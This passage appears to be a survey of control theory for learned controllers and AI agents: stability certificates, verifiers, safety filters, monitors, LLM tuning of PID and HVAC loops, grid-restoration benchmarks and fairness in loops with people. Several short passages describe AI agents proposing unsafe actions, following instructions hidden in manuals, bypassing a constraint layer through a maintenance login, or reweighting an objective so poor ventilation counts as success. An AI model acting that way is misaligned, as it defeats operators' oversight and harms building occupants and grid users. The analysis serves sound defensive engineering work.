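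*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* extends the approach to the secondary layer of frequency control. The learned component must be a strictly increasing function that passes through zero. The proof replaces the sines with straight lines and shows that the simplified grid converges from every starting state. Training for the 39-bus system took four and a half hours.

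In the reported test, a disturbance struck five buses at once. The learned controller recovered in about 4.4 seconds, compared with 7.1 for the linear version of the same design. The largest frequency deviation was 6% smaller and the control cost 8% lower. These gains are modest and come from a single pattern of disturbance. The controller has to infer the disturbance from the rate of change of frequency and from assumed values of inertia and damping, so it depends on the grid model more than Cui and colleagues' controllers do.

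Voltage control offers a similar choice of restrictions. Earlier designs required the controller at every bus to be increasing on its own. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) requires only that the controllers meet the condition collectively, which allows a wider range of controllers to be learned when buses can communicate. The test case was the University of California, San Diego microgrid, with operating data from the campus.

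### Replacing each neuron with an inequality

Quadratic constraints allow a proof to take account of a network's actual weights. For example, many networks use tanh neurons, whose output w always lies between zero and the input v, so w(v − w) ≥ 0. The proof uses this inequality in place of the exact curve and shows that V falls for every output that satisfies it.

On the island grid with one action per second, let u = k·tanh(ω). The inequality means that u = k·s·ω for some s between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9 − 0.1·k·s. Checking the two extremes is enough. The factor is 0.9 at s = 0, and at s = 1 it is above −1 when k is below 19, a limit that was absent from the continuous proof.

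But including s = 0 requires the plant to be stable without control. For an unstable plant, the engineer has to restrict the proof to smaller deviations, for which s stays above zero. The method also fails to prove that some stable networks are stable, because it covers combinations of neuron outputs that never occur.

With many neurons, the test becomes a linear matrix inequality, a condition on a matrix that standard solvers can check. The matrix has twice as many rows as there are states and neurons combined, so a plant with 4 states and a network with 64 neurons need 136 rows. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in training. An optimiser that knows each disturbance in advance calculates how a wind turbine should respond, and the network learns to imitate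 the optimiser without being told the disturbance. Training alternates between improving the imitation and satisfying the inequality.

Imitating a good controller does not guarantee stability. When Kamal and colleagues fitted a linear controller to the optimiser's decisions without a stability constraint, frequency stayed above the limit during the first dip but then began to diverge. When they added a constraint, the frequency settled.

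The certificate covers a linear model with four states: the speed, mechanical power and valve position of a diesel generator, and the rotor speed of a wind turbine. The main test was a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2-megawatt diesel generators and three 1-megawatt wind turbines. After a sudden imbalance of 0.75 megawatts, frequency fell to 59.35 Hz without the network, below the limit of 59.5 Hz, and to about 59.5 Hz with it.

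Kamal and colleagues call this performance "guaranteed", which seems too strong. The proof guarantees a return to the operating point, but not that the frequency stays above its limit. The controller learns to keep to the limit by imitation, and in the four-state model the frequency dipped slightly below it in some runs. The proof also does not cover two features of the detailed simulation: a deadband, which sets small commands to zero, and, in one case, a second such controller on the same microgrid.

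### Verifying a finished network

Engineers can also train a controller with few restrictions and search for a Lyapunov function that fits it, often by training a second neural network to serve as V. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains both networks together. A quick search looks for states where V does not fall, and training then corrects the networks there. Once the search finds no more failures, a slower program called a verifier tries to prove that none exist.

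The verifier takes a whole box of states and calculates a guaranteed bound on V after the next step. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller ones. In the island grid example, let V = ω² and suppose the controller applies u = 5·tanh(ω) once per second. The next deviation is then 0.9ω − 0.5·tanh(ω).

| Range of ω | Lowest V now | Upper bound on next V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
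| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2.01 | Inconclusive |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.94 | Proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.25 | 1.82 | Proved |

The first bound is loose because it combines the largest ω with the smallest tanh in the range, which never occur together. Splitting the range once is enough to fix this. But a box that touches the setpoint never passes, however small it is, because V is zero at the setpoint and the upper bound on V's next value is always positive. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that some earlier certificates left out a neighbourhood of the setpoint for this kind of reason. Engineers can check that neighbourhood with a separate linear analysis.

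The result is a certified region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the plant provably returns to its setpoint. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box the engineer chose. Under that requirement, Yang and colleagues always found a violation somewhere in the box for a simulated quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. They succeeded by requiring V to fall only inside the region they wanted to certify.

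The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of state variables. Ten divisions per variable give ten boxes for one variable but 100 million for eight. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a piecewise-linear V is co-NP-complete. This means that one bad state is enough to disprove a candidate, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper's tool divides the states into regions where V is linear, which makes each check simpler.

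| Plant with a neural controller | States | Tool | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yang and colleagues | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | Hyperlyve | 11 seconds |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | Hyperlyve | 53 minutes |
| Quadrotor, all states measured | 6 | Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor, distance sensor only | 8, including estimation errors | Yang and colleagues | 8.9 hours |

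The two tools ran on different hardware and different problems, so their times do not show which is faster. On the robot arm, two rival tools reached the one-hour time limit and a third failed with an error. Hyperlyve also handled a nine-state epidemic model in 17 seconds, but that model has no controller, and the time does not depend only on the number of states. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that even a search for violations, which falls short of a proof, could not validate the controller for a 12-state system.

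The certified region also tends to shrink as states are added. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the region covered 87% of the states of interest for a ring of two connected units, 30% for four and 0.85% for eight. Much of this decline is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits in a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight. The neural method still did better than a linear-quadratic regulator at every size, including eight units, where the regulator covered 0.55%.

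In the simplest model, a grid with ten generators has about twenty states, an angle and a frequency for each generator. That is far more than in these examples, so verifying a neural controller for a whole grid after training does not yet look practical. A single tank or heating loop often has only a few states, so verifying its controller should take little computation.

These proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Yang and colleagues found that in checking a six-state aircraft model, an earlier verifier had skipped part of the region it was supposed to cover. Once corrected, it could no longer complete the proof.

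### Barrier functions and safety filters

A safety filter does not require a proof about the neural network, so the network can be of any size and can keep learning. One type of filter uses a control barrier function b, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions for which

db/dt ≥ −α·b

where α is a chosen rate. The plant can approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

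Suppose frequency on the island must not fall more than 0.5 Hz below nominal, so b = ω + 0.5. Suppose also that α is 0.2 per second and the island has lost 2 megawatts. When ω is −0.4, the rule requires the battery to inject at least 1.4 megawatts, so the filter raises an AI proposal of 1.0 to 1.4 but leaves 1.6 unchanged. With several actuators and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposal. Kamal and colleagues mention earlier grid controllers that combine reinforcement learning with barrier functions.

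At the limit, the rule requires 1.5 megawatts. A battery that can inject only 1.2 megawatts cannot comply, so this b is not a valid barrier function for that battery. The hard part is finding a function that guarantees a permitted action in every state the filter lets the plant reach.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) found a way to certify the safety of some very large systems. They train a neural network to serve as a barrier certificate, a function whose values at the starting states and at the unsafe states lie on opposite sides of a fixed level that the plant can never cross. The method requires a monotone plant, meaning that a higher state now never leads to a lower one later. On a motorway, for example, adding cars at the start should not leave any stretch emptier later. The fullest state in a box of states then gives the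 worst case for the whole box, so checking a few corners replaces dense sampling. When the training loss reaches exactly zero, every check has passed and the certificate is valid.

The method certified a motorway with 1,000 sections in about nine minutes. For a network of 13,659 oscillators, with connections taken from a power grid model, it produced a safe controller and a certificate in 13 minutes with 13,666 simulator queries. One rival method did not converge on either problem within twelve hours, and another ran out of memory.

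These results do not certify neural control of a real grid that size, because the oscillator model has one angle per bus, no inertia, and a separate control input at every bus. The certificate proves only that the angles stay within limits, not that they settle. Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can embed other plants in larger monotone ones, though the resulting bounds are often looser.

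### Predictive filters and the Simplex arrangement

A predictive safety filter does not need a barrier function that covers every state. Before it accepts an action, it simulates the result and searches for a backup plan that would, from there, keep the plant within limits and end in a state known to be safe. If it finds one, it accepts the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it chooses the closest action that does leave a backup, or, if it finds none in time, carries out the next step of the stored plan.

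Suppose the island loses 2 megawatts while the battery is idle, and the battery can raise its output by only 0.5 megawatts per second. An AI that waits one second is still safe, since a full response from then on keeps the frequency deviation above −0.41 Hz. Waiting another second would bring the deviation to −0.38 Hz, which is still within the limit, but even the best response after that would let it reach −0.54 Hz. The filter therefore rejects a proposal to wait again and requires at least 0.16 megawatts during that second. A barrier function that uses only frequency would not account for how slowly the battery responds.

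The drawback is that the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, much as MPC does. If the filter already needs a good model and a fast optimiser, the owner may reasonably ask whether to use MPC and leave out the AI. The AI has to offer something that the optimiser lacks, such as a better long-term strategy.

A simpler approach, the Simplex arrangement, lets the AI run the plant while a monitor watches the state. A fallback controller takes over when the state nears the edge of the region from which the fallback can provably recover. The proof covers only the fallback, the monitor and the switch. The monitor has to switch early enough that the fallback can still recover after the worst action the AI could take before the next check.

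On the island with a 2-megawatt loss, the worst thing a 2-megawatt battery could do is absorb power at its maximum rate. If the monitor checks once per second, it must switch to the fallback when ω falls below −0.11 Hz to guarantee that ω stays above −0.5 Hz. If it checks ten times per second, it can wait until −0.46 Hz. A faster monitor lets the AI control the battery over a much wider range of frequencies, even if the AI itself remains slow.

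Filters don't reduce performance while the AI's proposals are acceptable. When they intervene often, the plant's performance depends mostly on the filter or the fallback, which is usually cautious. Staying within limits also doesn't imply good control, since an AI could swing the island's frequency between −0.4 and 0.4 Hz all day without breaking the limit.

### The objection that the model is wrong

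Like the classical proofs, these guarantees apply only to a model of the plant, and learned controllers are often most attractive where no good model exists. Some certificates are even further removed from the plant because they cover only a neural network's approximation of its physics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind, on the stability of a quadrotor. A successful proof there applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the drone and the approximation.

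Suppose, for example, that the island's filter is designed for a loss of 2 megawatts when the true loss is 2.2, and the AI always proposes less power than the filter requires. The frequency deviation then settles at −0.6 Hz, beyond the limit the filter was supposed to enforce.

Robust certificates address this by covering every case within a bound. If the engineer designs the filter for a loss of 2.2 megawatts and the true loss is 2, frequency settles at −0.4 Hz and the battery injects an extra 0.1 megawatts, which seems a small drawback. Cui and colleagues go further, since their proof doesn't depend on particular values of inertia or damping.

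Another reply is to build the certificate from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) works out the plant's equations from recorded data and trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together. In a simulation of a magnet levitating an iron ball, a solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions and a separate linear analysis covered the states nearest the setpoint. With this method, engineers don't need to write a model by hand, but the proof still depends on getting the right equations from the data.

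*Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) requires only knowledge of the grid's operating points, not an accurate dynamic model. Its neural networks satisfy some of the stability conditions because of their structure, but they are only trained to satisfy the others, which does not guarantee that they will. A low training loss at sampled points is weaker evidence of stability than Alavi and colleagues' complete set of checks.

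Keeping proved and estimated regions separate may be more honest. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) does this for inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. It certifies a base region by checking a dense lattice of states and bounding how much the equations can change between neighbouring points. Outside that region, it uses detailed simulations to estimate the probability that the inverters will stay synchronised, and reports the uncertainty. An operator could then allow a learned controller more freedom in the certified region than in the estimated one.

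These replies work better when the model has inaccurate parameter values than when it leaves out part of the system's physics. If the island's inertia could be anywhere from 8 to 12, the engineer can use the lowest value and limit the controller's slope to 15 instead of 19. But if the real system also has a one-second measurement delay that the model leaves out, the true slope limit at the lowest inertia is 8. A controller with a slope of 12 would then make the loop unstable, even though its robust certificate is valid.

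## AI agents that change the controller while it runs

A stability proof for a controller no longer applies once something alters that controller. Some AI agents would make such changes routinely. They might retune a PID loop as equipment ages, replace one controller with another, or choose a new goal for the plant. Control theorists have long had separate methods for each kind of change, and Eslami and Yu combine them into a single stability condition.

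### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu sort agency, the authority to change the control rule during operation, into five levels. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent may change | Type of system this creates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | The controller's parameters and the agent's own memory | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which controller or tool is in use, from a set list | Switched |
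| 4 | How parts such as estimators and planners connect | Hybrid |
| 5 | The goal, or the design of the controller | Hybrid, with a design that also evolves |

In a time-varying system, the coefficients of the equations change over time. A switched system jumps between several sets of equations. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes. These sudden changes can add or remove variables, as when an agent inserts a state estimator between the sensors and the controller.

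The levels measure how much authority a system has, not how intelligent it is. A language model that reads temperatures and sets valves under a fixed prompt is at level 1, while a few lines of code that choose between two controllers can be at level 3. Setpoints are a borderline case because a new setpoint is an ordinary output of the agent that chooses it, but a new goal for the PID loop below.

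### How two stable controllers can make an unstable loop

In a contrived example, two connected tanks can be run by either of two controllers. Each minute, controller A removes both tanks' existing deviations from their setpoints but creates a new deviation in tank 1, equal to twice tank 2's previous deviation. Controller B does the same with the tanks swapped. Either controller, used alone, brings both tanks to their setpoints within two minutes.

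Now suppose tank 2 starts 1 cm too high, and an agent changes controllers whenever the deviation has grown over the last minute. Controller A runs first and leaves tank 1 too high by 2 cm, so the agent switches to B. That leaves tank 2 too high by 4 cm, so the agent switches back, and the next deviations are 8 and 16 cm. Each switch looks reasonable, but keeping either controller for one more minute would have eliminated the deviation. Eslami and Yu warn that always selecting the controller that currently looks most effective can destabilise a loop in this way.

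### The stability budget

Their condition uses a Lyapunov function V for each controller. When the agent changes nothing and responds without delay, V falls at a natural rate γ. If γ is 1 per minute, V shrinks by at least 63% each minute. The agent's activities use up some of this decay, and the loop is stable if

γ > L₁·ρ + L₂·η + β·τ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂

| Cost | Source | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
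| L₁·ρ | Adaptation | ρ is the fastest rate at which parameters change, and L₁ is V's sensitivity to those changes |
| L₂·η | Changes of goal or design | η is their fastest rate, and L₂ is V's sensitivity to them |
| β·τ | Delay | τ is the longest total delay, and β is the decay lost per unit of delay |
| ln(ν₁)/T₁ | Switching controllers | ν₁ is the largest factor by which V can jump at a switch, and T₁ is the average time between switches |
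| ln(ν₂)/T₂ | Reconnecting components | ν₂ and T₂ are the same quantities for reconfigurations |

V can jump at a switch because each controller has its own V, and the same state may count as a larger deviation under the new one.

Suppose γ is 1 per minute and V can at most double at a switch. If only switching reduces the margin set by γ, ln(2)/T₁ must be below 1, so switches must average more than 0.69 minutes apart. If adaptation reduces the margin by 0.3 and delay by 0.2, only 0.5 remains for switching, and the average time between switches must exceed 1.39 minutes. If a slower language model increases the reduction from delay to 0.4, that time must exceed 2.31 minutes. If delay reduces the margin by 0.7, nothing remains for switching, and the guarantee fails however far apart the switches are.

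Several agents on one plant share the same budget. If one agent's retuning uses 0.4 and another agent's delays and switches use 0.7, each is within the budget of 1 but together they exceed it. Eslami and Yu point out that an agent generally cannot check the condition alone, so the agents need a common budget or a supervisor.

### What the budget leaves open

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. The two tanks show how much stricter than necessary it can be. For controller A, let V be tank 1's squared deviation plus 8 times tank 2's, with the weights swapped for controller B. V then at least halves every minute and can grow eightfold at a switch, so the condition requires more than three minutes between switches on average. If the engineer uses a weight of 100 instead of 8, the requirement falls to 1.43 minutes, even though the tanks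 are the same. In fact, two minutes with one controller is always enough.

The theorem behind the full budget also seems to need a small repair. It requires V to shrink as the plant settles, but V also measures how far the parameters and goal are from their final values, so the requirement can't be met while the agent holds those fixed. If V measures only the plant and the agent's memory, the proof works and the budget is unchanged, but the plant must then have the same operating point under every goal the agent may choose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that moves a room's setpoint from 21 °C to 16 °C.

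Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for a language model. They leave out errors caused by an agent misreading an ambiguous instruction.

Their tests used small simulated systems with no language model. For one system that switched between two stable modes, the formula predicted stability if switches were more than 1.30 seconds apart, and the simulated boundary was between about 1.2 and 1.35 seconds. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the γ used, 0.609 per second, ignores a delayed feedback term in the plant. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slower mode settles at a rate of only 0.10 per second, and the formula would require 7.7 seconds between switches.

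The simulations support the general pattern. Longer delays required longer waits between switches, and switching between two implementations of the same controller caused instability when it was frequent but not when it was rare. In the combined test, the loop settled at 0.217 under the budget and diverged at 4.662 over it. Those cases are too far apart to show how accurate the budget is near its limit.

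### Dwell time and hysteresis

The time a loop spends with one controller before switching is its dwell time. Hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction, can lengthen it. Suppose an agent computes a score at each moment, and switches to controller 1 when the score reaches +h and to controller 2 when it falls to −h. If the score can change by at most M per minute, switches are at least 2h/M minutes apart. With M at 0.5, setting h to 0.35 gives a minimum of 1.4 minutes, just above the 1.39 minutes required in the example.

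The hysteresis band works only if the score changes smoothly. A language model's judgement may jump from strongly positive to strongly negative, and the band then guarantees nothing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) makes a similar point about an older hysteresis formula, whose assumptions include a linear plant and bounded noise. Those assumptions have not been shown to hold for an AI agent, so the formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a proof.

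A timer is more dependable because it ignores the agent's reasons. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a filter that holds each controller for at least a minimum number of steps. Suppose that under any one controller, and without disturbances, a deviation after t steps is at most κ·ρᵗ times its starting size, where ρ is now the shrinkage per step. The state stays bounded for every possible sequence of proposals if the minimum exceeds

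log(κ) / log(1/ρ)

With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9 this is 10.4, so the filter must hold each controller for 11 steps. After those steps, the deviation is at most 94% of its starting size. The guarantee requires every controller on the list to be stable by itself. It would not cover a controller that the agent had just written.

### Language models that tune controllers

Retuning is a level 2 power. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes a basic workflow in which the model is given the current PID gains and some performance measures, proposes new gains, and is then given the resulting performance. The survey presents this as a way to improve the loop while keeping it stable. But if the loop controls a real plant, bad gains take effect there before anyone has measured what they do.

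Newer designs give the language model less of the arithmetic. In *GA-Agent* (2026), a genetic algorithm searches for gains by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates so far. The language model reviews each completed search and adjusts the search settings, including the range of permitted gains and the weights that define a good result. This role suits the model's strengths better, but adjusting the weights also gives it some influence over the goal.

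*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) instead has the model follow an engineer's tuning routine. Software diagnoses the control loop from its response, the model proposes gains, and a closed-loop test checks them. The paper warns that a model trained only to output gains may copy its training examples without learning how gains affect stability.

### Buildings and cooling systems

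In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none ready for routine use. Fifteen of the studies concerned control, and 12 of those used only simulation.

The main real-world evidence comes from a human-in-the-loop trial in one office, where a language model chose heating and cooling setpoints. The trial ran for about seven and a half weeks in two periods. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.3% drop in dissatisfaction with comfort against the baseline. Giving the model thermal images of the building made no significant difference. Energy savings that large may be due as much to a wasteful baseline as to the model, so the trial needs repeating in other buildings.

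*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5 set four room dampers, an outdoor-air damper, a chilled-water valve and a fan every five minutes in a simulated Tokyo office. The baseline was Guideline 36, a set of standard control rules from the engineering society ASHRAE. Over five summer days, the office used 6.8–7.4% less electricity under GPT-5 than under the rules, although GPT-5 had no training on the building.

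However, GPT-5 also brought in less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within its limit less often. Hot outdoor air needs cooling, so part of the saving may have come from poorer ventilation. An RL controller trained in the same simulator saved only 4.5%, but it improved both temperature and carbon dioxide compliance, which seems the better result for the people in the building.

Shioda and colleagues also tried gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that a building owner could run locally. Further training, with simulated outcomes as the reward, did not improve its control. It could not reliably predict what a command would do to temperature or carbon dioxide five minutes later. In a separate check, 4 of its 480 proposed commands were invalid. At that rate, a system making 120 decisions in a ten-hour day would average one invalid command a day, so it would need a rule for handling them.

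Small models can do better when they learn from a good controller. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) simulated a liquid cooling system based on the one in the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Rules based on Guideline 36 kept the servers within their temperature range 77% of the time, with cooling towers drawing 237 kilowatts. The best RL design kept them in range 96% of the time, with the towers drawing 207 kilowatts. Naug and colleagues then trained language models on the RL controller's decisions. The best of these, a Qwen model, had lower average server temperatures and tower power than the RL controller.

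These language models also explained control actions, but human experts found some of the explanations incomplete. One covered the coolant temperature correctly but did not account for how the controller had divided the flow between three branches, so an operator could not safely rely on it to decide whether the action was right.

So far, AI agents respond fast enough only for slow control loops. Neubauer and colleagues cite a chiller controller that took about two seconds per step and used 1.9% less energy than an expert's policy, in a simulation calibrated to a hospital plant. Agents that reason and use tools over several steps can take minutes to respond.

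### Simulated grids and a wheat field

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five language models on restoring power after faults in local distribution grids. The models requested reports, inspected locations and operated switches over four simulated hours. The score, called regret, was 0 if a model matched the best plan found by a search and 1 if it did no better than taking no action.

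Over 78,750 runs, every model had a median regret of 0, so at least half its runs matched the best plan. A minority of very poor runs raised the average to between 0.08 and 0.15. At the 95th percentile, regret was between 0.81 and 1, so about one run in twenty was as bad as doing nothing, or nearly as bad. With noisy reports, regret was 0.054 for an idealised version of conventional restoration software and 0.089 for the best language model.

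The models made an unsafe proposal about once in every five or six runs. A separate program, the guard, checked each attempt to connect a section to another supply and blocked 15,706 actions. Replaying these actions showed that 96.4% would have caused a physical violation, most often an overloaded line or transformer. No unsafe action took effect, which is evidence that the guard worked but not that the models were safe. Unlike any real guard, this one could test actions on the simulator's true state, while the models received only imperfect reports.

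All five models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and today's best models may do much better. But small changes to the set-up greatly affected the results. Cutting the instructions down to a list of permitted formats raised one model's average regret by 0.67 and slightly lowered another's.

*AgentiGrid* (2026) reports better results. An agent that set up and ran grid simulations for engineers issued the correct commands in all 120 sessions, with four language models. The task was fairly simple, and the agent did not operate the grid. Even if the sessions were independent, 120 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%.

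Language models may have their clearest advantage when conditions change. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) describes agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that managed irrigation and fertiliser for a simulated wheat crop over 241 days. One agent reviewed the results of earlier actions and advised the others, which puts the system at level 2. The agents roughly matched an RL controller in the conditions it had trained on, and did substantially better than it after the weather, location and soil changed. They needed 964 model calls, or four a day. A response time of minutes is fast enough at that pace, but an agent has only one harvest per season to learn from.

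### Letting the agent only propose changes

The usual remedy is to let the agent propose changes and have a deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, decide whether to carry them out. Safety filters do this for single actions. For changes to the controller, the stability budget shows what the program has to enforce.

A cap on how fast gains may change sets ρ, and a similar cap on changes of goal sets η. A time limit on the agent's answers sets τ, provided the program discards late answers and keeps the current controller running. A timer sets T₁. If the agent can choose only from controllers that engineers have already analysed, they can work out γ and ν₁ beforehand. The engineers then don't need to know how the language model works internally, which makes the constants much easier to estimate.

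Some of these rules are already common in simulators. Grid2Op, a simulator designed by the French transmission operator RTE, makes controllers wait before reconnecting a line and limits how fast generators can change output (*RL2Grid*, 2025). But in the prototypes for building control, Neubauer and colleagues found no formal constraint layer between the language model and the equipment.

Waiting times can also prolong a fault, for example by keeping a bad controller in place for ten minutes after the agent chooses it. The switch to the fallback controller should therefore be immediate, and only the switch back should have to wait. Each round trip is two switches, so that wait must be twice the average interval, or about 2.8 minutes where the budget requires an average of 1.39.

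Limiting how fast an agent can change the gain does not stop a slow drift. In the tank with a two-minute delay, an agent allowed to raise the gain by 0.05 a day could take it from 0.5 to 0.65 in three days, past the stability limit of 0.618. The program therefore needs to limit the gain itself as well. It also needs its own sensors, or at least its own checks on the sensors, because a wrong reading can make a dangerous proposal look harmless.

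The program can also miss other failures. Neubauer and colleagues note that language models read manuals and work orders, and that few designs guard against instructions hidden in such text. An agent that follows a hidden instruction may propose only changes that are within limits, which the program would not flag as violations. An agent with a second route to the equipment, such as a maintenance login, can bypass the program.

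An objective that is permitted but wrong is the hardest of these to catch. In Shioda and colleagues' simulation, software forced every command into the equipment's permitted range, and GPT-5 still ventilated the rooms less well than the standard rules did. They note that limiting commands this way doesn't guarantee comfort, ventilation or even stability. If an engineer had thought to set a minimum for outdoor air, it would have prevented some of the loss. But an agent at level 5 that can also change the weight the objective gives to air quality can make a stuffy building count as a success while the loop remains stable.

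## Mathematical results on loops that include people

People change how they respond to a controller with repeated use, unlike a water tank, which keeps responding to its valve in the same way. If a utility raises its electricity price at six every evening, some households will buy timers or batteries, which will change the effect of the same price. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique and study it alongside time inconsistency, the temptation to drop an announced policy once people have relied on it.

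A controller can hold total electricity use on target and still do a bad job by cutting power to the wrong households, because households, unlike litres of water in a tank, are not interchangeable. The controller's decisions also affect what data it receives. For example, a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) add in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* that sending people new information creates a feedback loop that did not exist when engineers gathered the data for their model.

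### Two users and one charging point

Suppose a controller measures only the total use of a shared resource and broadcasts one signal, such as a price, to all users. Each user responds with some probability. *On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two users and one unit of a resource, which could be a single charging point.

At each step, each of the two users switches between using and not using the charger with a probability equal to half the error in total use. If both use it or neither does, the error is one unit, so each user switches with probability one half. Once exactly one user has the charger, the error is zero and nobody switches again. Total use then stays on target, but the other user never gets to charge.

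The same thing happened on a larger scale when 100 simulated users shared 50 units. The error went to zero, but users who started with a unit kept an advantage over those who started without one.

A small amount of random switching fixes this. If each user switches with probability 1% when the total is right and 50% when it is wrong, each will use the charger half the time in the long run. Total use is then on target in 96% of steps instead of 100%, and each allocation lasts about 50 steps on average.

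### Ergodicity

A loop is ergodic if its long-run averages do not depend on where it started. For user i, whose use at step j is y_i(j), this means that

[y_i(0) + y_i(1) + … + y_i(k)] / (k + 1)

approaches the same number from every starting state as k grows. Different users may have different numbers.

To prove this, mathematicians look for an invariant measure, a probability distribution over the states of the whole loop that stays the same from one step to the next. The original charging example has at least two, one in which user 1 certainly has the charger and one in which user 2 does. If a loop has only one invariant measure and approaches it from every starting state, the loop is uniquely ergodic. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) argues that service providers need this property to write contracts, since without it they cannot promise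 a customer a particular average level of service.

### What integral action does to individual shares

Integral action is the standard way to remove a lasting offset, so it is an obvious way to keep a population's total use on target. Fioravanti and colleagues tested it on ten simulated users with a target of five active at a time. Each user's probability of being active depended on the broadcast signal.

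| Signal | Each of users 1–5 | Each of users 6–10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |

The PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) calculates its signal s as

s(k) = s(k−1) + 0.1·e(k) + 0.4·e(k−1)

where e is the target minus the average of the last two totals. The expected total is exactly right both for signals below 1 and for signals above 5, so the controller has no reason to leave either range. Over 2,000 simulated runs, it kept average use on target. But user 1 was active almost all the time if the controller's internal state started at 50, and almost never if it started at −50.

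The signal probably would not stay in the low range forever. It still varies at random, and if it ever rose above 1, the large error there would push it past 5. The reported results stop at about 1,000 steps, but from a start of −50 this rise would typically take tens of thousands. At one decision a day, that is a lifetime or more, so user 1 would benefit little from it.

Fioravanti and colleagues also proved that a loop with integral action cannot be uniquely ergodic if users choose from a finite set of actions, the filter is a finite moving average and all the numbers are rational, as they are on a digital computer. In the example, the errors are multiples of one half, so the signal can only move in multiples of 0.05. A signal that starts at 0 and one that starts at 0.02 will therefore always stay at least 0.02 apart.

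The theorem means that fair shares are not guaranteed, but they are still possible. If all ten users responded to the signal in the same way, they would have equal shares under the PI controller too. The theorem does not cover people who adjust their use smoothly, for example by turning a heater down slightly as the price rises. An ordinary stable PI loop can be ergodic in that case.

### The positive theorem

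Fioravanti and colleagues repeated the simulation with a controller that loses 1% of its previous signal at each step:

s(k) = 0.99·s(k−1) + 0.1·e(k) + 0.401·e(k−1)

Both starting states then led to the same long-run average for user 1, but average total use stayed below target. This controller's long-run gain is about 50, so average use must stay at least 0.1 users below target to keep the signal above 5. If the controller lost 10% of its signal per step, the effect of the starting state would fade about ten times as fast, but the shortfall would grow to about one user.

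Their positive theorem gives conditions under which the loop has a unique invariant measure and converges to it from every starting state. The controller and filter must be linear and stable, meaning that their internal states fade once their input stops, which excludes integral action. Each user's own state must also follow a stable linear rule with random inputs. The probabilities of the possible responses must vary smoothly with the signal, and each must stay above some fixed positive number for every signal. A related theorem covers users who choose from a finite set of actions, if they can get from any combination of choices to any other without following a fixed cycle.

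The theorem sets no limit on the controller's gain, which seems surprising after the example of the unstable tank. On-off users cannot use more than their maximum, so their total use cannot grow without bound, but it can still swing between everyone being off and everyone being on. The theorem guarantees predictable long-run shares, and engineers have to check separately that the total stays near its target.

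### Equal impact

Zhou and colleagues use these results to define two kinds of fairness for AI systems that make repeated decisions about people. Equal treatment means that everyone gets the same information and the same outcome in one pass through the loop. Equal impact means that, over the long run, each person's average outcome settles at a number that does not depend on the starting state and is the same for everyone, or for everyone who matches on a permitted attribute such as income. Ergodicity is therefore necessary for equal impact but does not guarantee it.

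The two standards can conflict. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This is equal treatment, but people in a group with lower incomes will default on that amount more often, and the lender will then refuse them further loans. A limit of three times a person's salary treats people differently, but more of them can repay and build a credit history.

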